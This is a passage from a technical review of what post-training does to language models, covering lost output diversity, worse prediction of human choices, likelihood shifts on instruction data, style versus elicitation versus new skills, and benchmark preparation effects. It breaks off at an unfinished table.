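Li and colleagues compared only base models and finished models, so their results can't show which post-training stage is responsible. Newer studies have tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 after each stage.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave models a distribution and asked them to draw from it. One prompt asked for a fair coin flip, for example, and another for a number from 1 to 5 with unequal chances. They asked each of five such questions 200 times and compared the answers with the requested distribution, using total variation distance:

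distance = ½ × sum of |share of answers − requested probability|

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. A model that outputs "heads" 98% of the time when asked for a fair coin flip has a distance of 0.48.

Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied the answers of 13 Olmo 3 7B checkpoints were. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, stories and contested questions. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers measured variety as the average distance between these lists.

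| Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B: distance from the requested distribution | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| Olmo 3 Think: share of the base model's variety | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct: share of the base model's variety | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

In OLMo 2, SFT and DPO contributed about equally to the increase, and reinforcement learning added a little more. Each stage was applied on top of the previous ones, so these results don't show what DPO would have done without SFT. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open model families, where the probabilities for the first token of an answer became more concentrated at every stage.

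In Olmo 3, which training stage affected variety most depended on the data. Think lost 62% of the base model's variety in SFT, where it trained on reasoning written by two models. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint, and a second round of SFT on data from more sources raised its variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. SFT can therefore widen a model's range of answers if the new data is more varied than what the model already writes. Instruct then lost much more variety in DPO than Think did, perhaps because it had more left to lose.

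Reinforcement learning does not necessarily narrow a model much by itself. Karouzos and colleagues also tested six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and these kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety. This result does not hold for every kind of reward. On stories, these models kept nearly all of the base model's variety but beat it in only about half of comparisons, and their training had not rewarded good stories.

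Further training alone does not cause the narrowing either. Jang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had been pretrained further, mostly on code. Its distance was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the original base model and 0.540 for the instruction-trained version. Mistral 7B's distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after post-training that its developers describe as SFT without reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the effect does not require that method.

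The models may still contain the information they fail to use. In a separate test, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a distribution in the prompt. The average distance from that distribution was 0.52 when the model drew one answer at a time, but 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities. Because the prompt stated the distribution, the second result shows only that the model interpreted the request correctly. But GPT-4o also did better when describing a distribution on 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where the prompt did not give the answer. Its description of public opinion was at a distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 for the answers it gave while playing 100 different people.

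Both studies measure what models write, not how well they predict what others write. In the two-phrasings example, post-training slightly reduces the total variation distance from people's answers, from 0.50 to 0.48, but makes the log-likelihood worse. Variety can also fall while predictions improve. If the post-trained model had stopped writing useless continuations and split its probability evenly between the two phrasings, it would have had less variety than the base model, but its predictions would have been perfect.

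To separate these effects on tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On a set of short Python problems, 38% of the drop in variety remained, so most of the drop came from making fewer mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. In creative writing, Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's variety but beat it in more than 97% of comparisons, which resembles the two-phrasings example. But the wording of Think's stories became more varied even as their meanings converged, so a real model can concentrate on a few kinds of answer without repeating the same sentences.

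### Predicting what people choose

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. They then measured the log-likelihood that models gave to the responses in a held-out portion of the transcripts. Each transcript includes the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far, so the model predicts a particular person's next choice.

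In one experiment, participants saw a series of compound words and pressed one key if the word existed and another if it did not. One participant was shown "seaplane" and pressed the key for a non-existent word. Training a model to give correct answers tends to make that response improbable, but a model that predicts people well has to assign some probability to such mistakes.

Post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families predicted these choices worse than their base models in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues report a Cohen's d (the difference in averages divided by the spread of individual values) of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small by the usual standards but were consistent across families and sizes. The gap grew across generations of Qwen's instruction-tuned models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5,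 while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

Concentration explains only part of this, because post-training also changes which answers a model ranks highest. In experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models' first choices matched people's less often than base models' did. Greater confidence in the same first choices would not have changed how often they matched. The Shannon game also shows this change in ranking. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture human habits and biases that training for correct answers then overwrites.

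Further training can also improve a base model's predictions of human choices. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on an earlier and smaller collection of such transcripts, predicted people's choices better than its base model did, even in experiments unlike those in its training data. The effect size was 0.28, larger than the average loss from ordinary post-training. Those losses therefore probably come mainly from what post-training usually aims for, rather than from further training itself.

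### Why SFT alone seemed to change so little

These results seem to conflict with those of Chatterjee and colleagues, who found that SFT barely changed the per-token likelihoods of Tülu 2 responses in most of their models. There are at least three possible explanations: the drops in likelihood could come from later stages of training, they could affect similar data but not the training data itself, or they could result from how researchers formatted the text.

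*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) provides the best evidence for choosing between them. The paper uses 10,000 prompt-response pairs from Tülu 3's SFT mixture and another 10,000 from Infinity-Instruct, a different instruction dataset, and reports the log-likelihood of each response given its prompt under hundreds of models. The table gives the average change in log-likelihood for four pairs of models, in nats per response.

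| Starting model | Further training | Change on Tülu 3 responses | Change on Infinity-Instruct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | DPO on Tülu 3's preference data | −24.0 | −32.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Tülu 3 | +43.3 | −9.9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B Instruct | Tülu 3 | +108.4 | −34.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | Infinity-Instruct | +5.1 | +5.4 |

The first row supports the explanation based on later stages. DPO made the responses from Tülu 3's own SFT mixture less likely, as well as those from the other dataset. Likelihood displacement refers to a drop in the likelihood of the preferred responses in DPO's pairs, but here the drop extends to data from the previous stage.

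Oyama and colleagues also scored each response after an empty prompt. Subtracting this score from the score with the real prompt measures how much the prompt helps the model predict the response. For Tülu 3 responses, this difference grew slightly during DPO, from 97.3 to 99.6 nats. Their log-likelihood fell by about 26 nats without the prompts and 24 with them. DPO had therefore made this kind of text less likely in general, and the model still used the prompt about as effectively as before. On Infinity-Instruct, the difference shrank by 7.2 nats, which accounts for less than a quarter of the fall in log-likelihood.

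The second and third rows support the explanation based on similar data. Training on Tülu 3 made Tülu 3 responses much more likely and Infinity-Instruct responses less likely, although both datasets consist of instructions and answers. In KL divergence, the models moved towards one source and away from the other. However, training Qwen2 on Infinity-Instruct made responses in both datasets slightly more likely. Lower likelihoods on similar data could still account for much of what Li and colleagues found, because most of their nine collections were at best similar to the models' training data.

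Both explanations can also apply to the same model. If we subtract the log-likelihood that Tülu 3 lost during DPO from Qwen2.5's gains, the resulting model would still be about 19 nats ahead of its base model on Tülu 3 responses but 42 nats behind on Infinity-Instruct. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different models. It suggests that, after SFT and DPO, a model could predict its own SFT data better than its base model does but predict another team's instruction data worse.

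Formatting is a poor explanation for the losses as a whole. Oyama and colleagues scored every model with its chat template, which usually puts a base model at a disadvantage, and still found losses on Infinity-Instruct. The two Tülu 3 models in the first row were both trained on the same template, so unfamiliar markers cannot explain the difference between them. Binz and colleagues left the template out of their main comparison and found that adding it made the instruction-tuned models even worse at predicting people. Jang and colleagues gave OLMo 2's base model solved examples and its SFT model a chat template. When they gave both models the same examples, the SFT model's distance was 0.317, almost the same as the 0.321 in the table.

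The format can still change the size of a loss, which matters most for the study by Li and colleagues. They do not say whether they used chat templates, or whether they scored whole conversations or only the assistant's replies. Chatterjee and colleagues found that SFT tends to make the user's messages less likely, so scoring whole conversations would exaggerate the loss on chat data.

Some of the apparent conflict also comes from comparing per-response totals with per-token values. If the Tülu 3 responses averaged 300 tokens, Qwen2.5's total gain of 43.3 nats would be 0.14 nats per token, which could be hard to see in Chatterjee and colleagues' per-token histograms.

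## What do the gains and losses show about what post-training teaches?

A model can assign a higher likelihood to GPT-4o's maths solutions because it has learned how GPT-4o lays out a solution or because it has got better at maths. Oyama and colleagues also scored each response without its prompt, which helps to separate these two explanations.

### Splitting a gain in two

Write ∅ for an empty prompt, and call the difference between the two scores the prompt's help:

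help = log P(y | x) − log P(y | ∅)

Any likelihood gain is then the sum of two parts:

gain = [ log P_post(y | ∅) − log P_base(y | ∅) ] + [ help_post − help_base ]

The first bracket is the gain on the response as a piece of text, whatever the question was. It covers style, format and length. The second is the change in how much the prompt helps the model to predict the response. Here is an invented example, in nats:

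| Model | With the prompt | Without the prompt | Prompt's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −40 | −70 | 30 |
| Post-trained | −30 | −58 | 28 |
| Change | +10 | +12 | −2 |

After post-training, the response is 10 nats more likely with the prompt and 12 nats more likely without it. The prompt helps slightly less than before, so by this measure the whole gain comes from style.

The split is only approximate. The question can often be inferred from the response itself. After "The capital of France is", a model can predict "Paris" without the prompt, so some of what it learns about geography would show up in the first bracket. A prompt can also ask for a particular style, such as three bullet points, and learning to follow such requests will show up as a gain in the second bracket. An empty prompt is an unusual input for a chat model, and may lower its score for reasons unrelated to the response.

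Whether the prompt helps more or less after post-training also depends on the units. In the example, the prompt removes 30 of the base model's 70 nats, or 43%, and 28 of the post-trained model's 58, or 48%. The reduction is smaller in nats but larger as a percentage, because post-training had already lowered the total.

### Measuring the prompt's help token by token

Researchers already use the prompt's help to judge training data. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines it for a single example by comparing two models, one fine-tuned with the inputs and one without. The result can be negative when the input makes the right output harder to predict. *From Quantity to Quality* (2023) compares one model's scores with and without the instruction, and *T-SHIRT* (2025) writes this comparison as a ratio:

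difficulty = perplexity with the prompt / perplexity without it

If the response in the example has 100 tokens, the base model's ratio is exp(−0.30), or 0.74. A ratio of one or more means that the prompt doesn't help, and developers who use this score discard such examples. They prefer high ratios among the remaining examples because they think the model has the most to learn where the prompt helps it least.

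Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, apply the idea to single tokens and reach almost the opposite conclusion. They train hardest on the tokens where the prompt helps most. For each token of a training response, they compute its probability under the frozen base model twice, with and without the problem, keeping the earlier tokens of the response in place. They then express the help as a share of what there was to explain:

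share = [ log P(token | x, earlier tokens) − log P(token | ∅, earlier tokens) ] / [ −log P(token | ∅, earlier tokens) ]

The researchers count negative values as zero. Suppose a token has probability 0.02 without the problem and 0.5 with it. The problem raises the token's log-probability by 3.22 nats out of a possible 3.91, a share of 0.82. A token with probability 0.95 both with and without the problem has a share of zero. In the researchers' examples, words such as "substitute", "sneakers" and "charged" had high shares, while "is" and "boxed", which is part of the command that frames a final answer, had shares of zero.

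The share then sets how hard SFT pushes on the token:

weight = p·k / (1 + p·k), where k = exp(share / 0.3) − 1

Here p is the token's probability under the model being trained. The token with a share of 0.82 gets a weight of 0.88, and a token with a share of zero gets no push.

Gu and colleagues trained two maths models on 30,000 worked solutions, then sampled 16 answers to every problem in six benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

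| Training | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.5 | 17.2 |
| Ordinary SFT | 13.8 | 19.7 |
| SFT weighted by each token's probability | 26.3 | 31.7 |
| SFT weighted by the prompt's help | 31.5 | 38.5 |

Removing the prompt's contribution from the weights lowered the smaller model's score from 31.5 to 21.9. The method also did slightly better than DAPO, a form of reinforcement learning, which brought the same model to 30.5. The improvement on code was smaller. A 3-billion-parameter coding model scored 30.9 before training, 32.8 after ordinary SFT and 35.4 with the new weights.

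These results suggest that much of what ordinary SFT fits in a worked solution does little to help the model solve problems. They are weaker evidence about whether SFT can teach a new skill, because the method gives almost no weight to tokens that are very improbable under the model. If the problem raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, its share is 0.5 but its weight is only 0.004. The method mostly strengthens tokens that already have appreciable probability under the base model, and Gu and colleagues tested it on models that had already trained heavily on maths or code. The smaller maths model scored 28.9 after training on a thousand examples and only 30.8 after training on a hundred thousand. We would expect such a small difference if the examples were drawing out an ability the model already had.

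### The case for style and elicitation

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this view its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which formats to use when responding to people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for post-training.

The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and usually preferred them to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In a separate test, training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as much data from the same source did not improve its answers. Adding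 30 conversations to the original 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in multi-turn chats from 45% to 76%.

The model's likelihoods did not reflect this success. As training went on, its perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, even though ChatGPT rated the answers it generated more highly. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose which version to keep by looking at the model's answers to 50 held-out prompts. Repeated passes over a thousand examples may have made the model overconfident about wording, as in the example of two equally good phrasings, without making its answers worse.

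In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's choice. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and the two models differed most near the start of an answer. Two other pairs of models, both trained with SFT alone, gave similar results.

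This fits the capital of France example, where the gain came from starting an answer. Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without training, by giving base models a prompt with a short description of an assistant and three example answers in a polished style. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their chat versions on a test that scored answers for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and accuracy.

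Even the examples may be unnecessary. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) adjusted a base model's token probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made the end token more likely as the answer grew longer, penalised words already used, and raised or lowered the probability of 15 particular tokens throughout. With all three rules, Llama 2 7B's answers beat those of a version fine-tuned on LIMA's data 24.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the unadjusted base model. Dropping any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

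The rules don't depend on the question, so any relevance the answers had to it came from the base model. The 24.4% win rate is still well below the 50% that would indicate equal quality, and some of the answers were coherent but unhelpful.

Training on responses alone comes much closer to matching normal training. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned models on LIMA's responses after an empty prompt, which directly trains only the part of the split that measures log-likelihood without the prompt. The resulting models won 43.3% of comparisons with normally trained ones for Llama 2 7B and 43.7% for the first OLMo 7B. The OLMo result is especially useful because OLMo's developers had not deliberately put instruction data into pretraining.

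*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) found much the same with four newer base models and three datasets. Human evaluators accepted 90% of the answers from Gemma 2 9B trained only on responses. In direct comparisons with models trained on prompt-response pairs, a GPT-4 judge preferred the response-only version 40% of the time. When the response-only version lost, the other model had often chosen a format better suited to the request. Training on pairs therefore seems to teach which format suits which prompt.

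Hewitt and colleagues also used likelihoods to test the prompt's role. They checked whether, after an instruction, the model gave the matching response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction.

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo 7B | 74.5% | 74.3% |

The base models matched responses to instructions as well as the tuned ones did. They failed to answer questions because other kinds of continuations were even more probable. The percentages probably depend partly on length, since a short response to the wrong question can have a higher total probability than a long response to the right one. This affects both columns.

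Most of these studies tested conversation, where style strongly influences which model wins. A more recent paper that includes maths, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026), restates the hypothesis in terms of information. It defines a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score using that model. The program can contain a prompt, extra parameters or training data. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once the base model is available.

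This definition is closely linked to likelihoods because the researchers use the model itself to compress the prompts and training data in a program, and text to which the model assigns high probability compresses well. For example, a response with a log-likelihood of −100 nats takes up about 144 bits.

The tested models came from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before developers add most of the instruction data. Without help, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. That is hardly enough information to teach arithmetic from scratch, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the base model.

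### The case for new skills

The number of examples a model needs depends on what the test measures. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports experiments with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models, scored on whether their answers were right. A handful of examples was enough to teach the style of an answer, but scores in maths and multi-step reasoning kept rising with more data, following a power law. With suitable training, models also became better at using facts they had not learned in pretraining. LIMA's plateau came from ratings of helpfulness, which may not show whether a model is getting better at maths.

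Methods that teach style well can leave a large gap in maths performance. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the difference between Llama 2 and its chat version is superficial. They trained only the base model's last layer, which turns the final hidden vector into token scores, to imitate the chat model. They then compared the result with simpler methods on GSM8K.

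| Version of Llama 2 | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Base model with the prompt from Lin and colleagues | 4.9% | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Only the last layer trained | 14.0% | 22.6% |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 32.4% |

The last layer alone recovered an average of 58% of the chat model's improvement in maths and 78% of its improvement in truthfulness. It recovered all of the improvement on tests of toxic and harmful answers.

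One problem in the maths test asks for the total cost of three batches of pastries. The model with the new last layer set out its solution much as the chat model did and correctly calculated the three amounts as $204, $160 and $330, but it added them up to $894 instead of $694. For the first digit of the total in the chat model's answer, the base model ranked "8" highest, while the chat model ranked "6" highest.

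A digit like this contributes little to a likelihood gain. Suppose an 80-token solution has ten style tokens that gain 1 nat each, and the probability of the right digit rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Only the change in the digit makes the answer correct, but it accounts for just 2.2 of the 12.2 nats gained, or less than 0.03 nats per token when averaged over the response.

The count of shifted tokens can miss it too. Lin and colleagues treat a token as shifted only if the base model ranked it below third place. If "6" was the base model's second choice, the change from a wrong answer to a right one would not count. Their test also has the base model continue from the chat model's text, so on a long problem the chat model may already have done the difficult steps. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which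 moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

Small changes also add up across a long solution. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.95, it finishes without a mistake 36% of the time. At 0.99, it does so 82% of the time. The total log-likelihood gain on those 20 steps is only 0.82 nats, less than half the gain from learning to start an answer in the capital of France example.

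Chen and colleagues may still overestimate how much of the improvement is a new skill. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got lower scores by training only the last layer of Olmo 3 7B than by using much shorter programs, so an ability can be easy to draw out of a base model even if changing the last layer doesn't do it. They also reply to the argument from data, saying that a model can reach a good score with very little information and still need much more to reach the best possible one. Olmo 3 32B scored 72.2% with 545 bytes and 78.4% with about 150 kilobytes, and even the longest programs they tried did little better.

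But their own results don't rule out new skills. They ran the same test on models before and after post-training. The Olmo 3 7B base model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained model needed almost no help to reach the same score, which looks like elicitation. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best score the researchers could reach was 58.4% with the base model and 82.8% with the post-trained one. Either the base model had an ability that none of their methods could find, or post-training added something. Their method can't settle which, because it can show that a program of a certain length is enough, but not that no shorter program exists. The post-training data also included GSM8K's training problems.

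Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B false statements, such as that Seattle is in France. They replaced the model's hidden vectors, one at a time, with vectors from a matching true statement and recorded which replacements made the model more likely to call the statement true. The replacements that had this effect were in almost the same places before and after post-training, with correlations of 0.98 or higher. Vectors from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but vectors from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones beside them. Post-training also changed the internal direction associated with refusing a request, but hardly changed the one associated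 with truth.

A larger change isn't necessarily a new skill. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of fine-tuning on instruction data. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, mainly affected how sentences began. Full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's parameters, changed token probabilities throughout the answer and made the answers less accurate. Many of the wrong details came from training examples about similar subjects, which supports Ren and Sutherland's suggestion that fine-tuned models reuse pieces of their training answers. Ghosh and colleagues limit their conclusions to single-turn chat and say that other kinds of data may teach a model more.

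### Elicitation and creation

The superficial alignment hypothesis claims that post-training mainly changes style and that a model's abilities come from pretraining. Lambert rejects the first claim but keeps the second in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects. He compares a base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis and engine. Teams rarely change these during a season, but they still make the car much faster by improving everything around them. The Allen Institute raised the average score of one of its models, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 with most of its pretraining unchanged.

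On this view, "superficial" is the wrong word for post-training, because it can turn a base model into one that reasons at length. The Interconnects essay accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but argues that drawing out existing ones is far more efficient and that it is hard to know whether a skill is new. It notes that even when large fine-tuning datasets seem to teach maths, most of the improvement comes early in training.

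*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that a small model, OLMo 2 1B, needed only minimal examples of the right structure during SFT, and that its reasoning then improved during reinforcement learning. This would mean that SFT teaches form, at least when reinforcement learning follows. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning created the reasoning, since OLMo 2's base models had already trained on maths problems.

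Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to define the difference. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in theory it can already produce anything. What matters is what it can produce in practice, with a limited number of attempts and a limited amount of search. They call this the model's accessible support. Elicitation makes behaviour within it more reliable, and creation extends it. They describe four situations:

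| Behaviour in the base model | What post-training has to do |
|---|---|
| Common | make it more consistent |
| Rare, but appears in enough attempts | find the successes and reinforce them |
| Requires a series of improbable steps | add search, tools or feedback on the steps |
| Effectively absent | bring in new information |

In the second situation, training makes a rare success common, which is easy to mistake for creating a new ability. In the solution behind DPO, training multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of success by about 22,000, so the model now succeeds 96% of the time. The log-probability of a correct answer rises by 6.9 nats, and the score on a benchmark of such problems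 would rise from near zero to near perfect, although the base model could already find the answers.

SFT can also go beyond elicitation. Li and Liu point out that the SFT loss raises the likelihood of whatever responses developers supply, including ones from a stronger model or a long search. In the letter puzzles described earlier, base models assigned the solutions very low probability, yet one model solved about a third of the puzzles after ordinary SFT. The loss that favoured already probable tokens failed on these puzzles, and the weights used by Gu and colleagues would probably have the same weakness.

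Li and Liu make a conceptual argument and run no experiments, and the boundary they draw depends on how many attempts you allow. A researcher with a large budget could find an ability that appears once in ten thousand answers, but an ordinary user would almost never see it. Their distinction is most useful for deciding what evidence to require. A developer who says that training created an ability should show that the base model could not produce it within a stated number of attempts.

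The likelihood of a single demonstration can't provide that evidence. A base model may give GPT-4o's solution a log-likelihood of −200 nats, so it will never write that solution, and still solve half of such problems in its own words. It may also give a correct solution a fairly high likelihood but always get the problem wrong, because a wrong solution that differs by one digit is slightly more probable.

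### Which patterns would favour each view

Total gains have the same weakness. In the earlier example, the response gained 10 nats in total, 12 from the text alone and −2 from the prompt's help. Suppose another post-trained model also scores −30 with the prompt, but −68 without it. Its total gain is also 10 nats, but only 2 come from the text alone. The other 8 come from the prompt's help, which has grown from 30 to 38 nats, so this model has mostly become better at using the question.

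That improvement could still be elicitation. To find out, researchers can put a few solved examples before the question and measure the prompt's help under the base model again, keeping the examples in both scores:

help with examples = log P_base(y | examples, x) − log P_base(y | examples)

If the help rises from 30 to 37 nats, the examples have drawn out nearly everything that training appeared to add. If it rises only to 31, training has probably done something that the examples could not. A better prompt might still close that gap, so this test can give stronger evidence that training elicited an existing skill than that it taught a new one.

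| Pattern on held-out responses | View it favours |
|---|---|
| The response gains about as much without its prompt as with it | Style |
| The prompt's help grows, but solved examples give the base model the same help | Elicitation |
| The prompt's help grows well beyond that, mostly at tokens that decide whether the answer is right | New skill |
| This extra help keeps growing with more training data and extends to new kinds of problem | New skill |

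The responses have to be held out because memorisation can be mistaken for a skill. A model that has memorised a training response will predict it much better with the response's prompt than without a prompt, so the prompt helps more even if the model has learned nothing it could use elsewhere.

Changes in the likelihood of decisive tokens need to be measured separately, or they will be obscured by changes in the rest of the response. One way is to compare a correct solution with a copy that has a single wrong digit, subtracting the wrong version's log-likelihood gain from the right version's. Gains on the text before that digit cancel, including any due to style, because that text is the same in both versions. In the pastry problem, suppose the probability of the correct digit, "6", rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while that of the wrong digit, "8", falls from 0.8 to 0.05. The correct digit gains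 2.2 nats and the wrong one loses 2.8, a difference of 5 nats.

Like its size, the sign of the total change in likelihood is a poor guide to what post-training teaches. LIMA's answers improved while held-out responses became less likely. In the scores from Oyama and colleagues, DPO made Tülu 3 responses less likely, while the amount by which the prompt raised their likelihood grew slightly. A model could also learn to solve more problems but assign the data less likelihood overall, if it words its solutions differently from the people or models that wrote the data.

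## When does a benchmark gain after post-training reflect a general gain in capability?

Developers who announce a new model usually report benchmark scores rather than likelihoods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and the score is normally the share that the model answers correctly. If the score rises after post-training because the model has become more capable, the model should also do better on other questions that need the same ability. But the score may have risen only because the training mixture prepared the model for that one test.

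### How a mixture can raise a score

A model's benchmark score can rise just because post-training teaches it the answer format. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects, lists four options for each question, and the model has to choose A, B, C or D. Suppose a base model knows the answer to 60% of the questions but can match the answer to its letter for only half of those, and guesses on all the other questions. It would score 47.5% on average. If post-training teaches it to match every answer it knows to the right letter, its average score rises to 70% with no gain in knowledge.

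Some mixtures also contain training questions made for the benchmark, or close variants of them. *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model from the chip maker AMD. Its SFT mixture of 2.3 million examples includes MMLU's auxiliary training set, and training went through the mixture three times. For the last stage of pretraining, Liu and colleagues had another model turn the training questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, into short programs, then changed the numbers to produce new problems with reliable answers. These problems supplied 28.5 million tokens for that stage, which also included the Tülu 3 SFT mixture. A comparison of Instella's base and post-trained models on GSM8K is therefore between two models that have both been trained on variants of its training questions.

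This practice is legitimate because the test questions themselves are different. A leak is more serious because the model trains on the test questions and can memorise the answers. Developers look for leaks by comparing the training data with the test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items to check for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning in different words. This can find copies and paraphrases, but a clean result doesn't show how much the model has practised the format or the type of question.

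### Giving every model the same preparation

*Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes fine-tuning every model on the same large set of task data before comparing scores. This is meant to correct for earlier training on such data without having to find out how much each model received.

They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models trained after November 2023 did better than older ones that had used the same amount of computation. To measure the lead, the researchers fitted this equation:

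accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r

C is the pretraining computation, c is the point at which models start to beat random guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the models for three epochs. For MMLU they used the auxiliary training set that is also in Instella's mixture, which has about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K they used about 600,000 maths examples. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the newer models' lead disappeared on both benchmarks. In a related analysis, the remaining lead was −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2. The GSM8K estimate is imprecise enough that the true difference could be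 about six points in either direction.

They also created the lead artificially by fine-tuning only some of the older models, which then pulled ahead by slightly more than the newer ones had. Fine-tuning both groups removed the difference.

The best evidence about what the newer models had learned came from changing the question format. The benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag normally use "cloze" scoring, which takes the full answer text with the highest likelihood as the model's choice. Newer models had no significant lead with this scoring. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, a lead about as large as the one on MMLU appeared. If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have led in both formats. Cloze scoring also removed their lead on MMLU. The newer models had become better at multiple choice, but they did not know noticeably more than older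 models trained with the same amount of computation.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of maths problems could teach an older model some mathematics as well as the format. Equal scores after fine-tuning show that task data can produce the newer models' advantage, but not that the advantage was superficial.

The correction was also incomplete on harder tests. Fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead by only 19% on MMLU Pro, which has ten options per question, and by 33% on the hardest MATH problems. Both remaining leads were statistically significant. The fine-tuning questions had mostly offered four options, so the researchers cut MMLU Pro's questions to four as well. The remaining lead then fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same general pattern in 36 instruction-tuned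 and chat models. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, before long reinforcement learning on reasoning became common.

### What equal preparation does to rankings

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark (1,464 runs in total), then checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

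Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore agreed on about 88% of pairs, up from 76%. Among maths benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Much of the models' apparent specialisation therefore came from differences in preparation.

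The 61 models include many base models and their post-trained versions. The table gives ranks from a question-answering comparison for the five base models that ranked highest before fine-tuning.

| Model | Base, before | Post-trained, before | Base, after | Post-trained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
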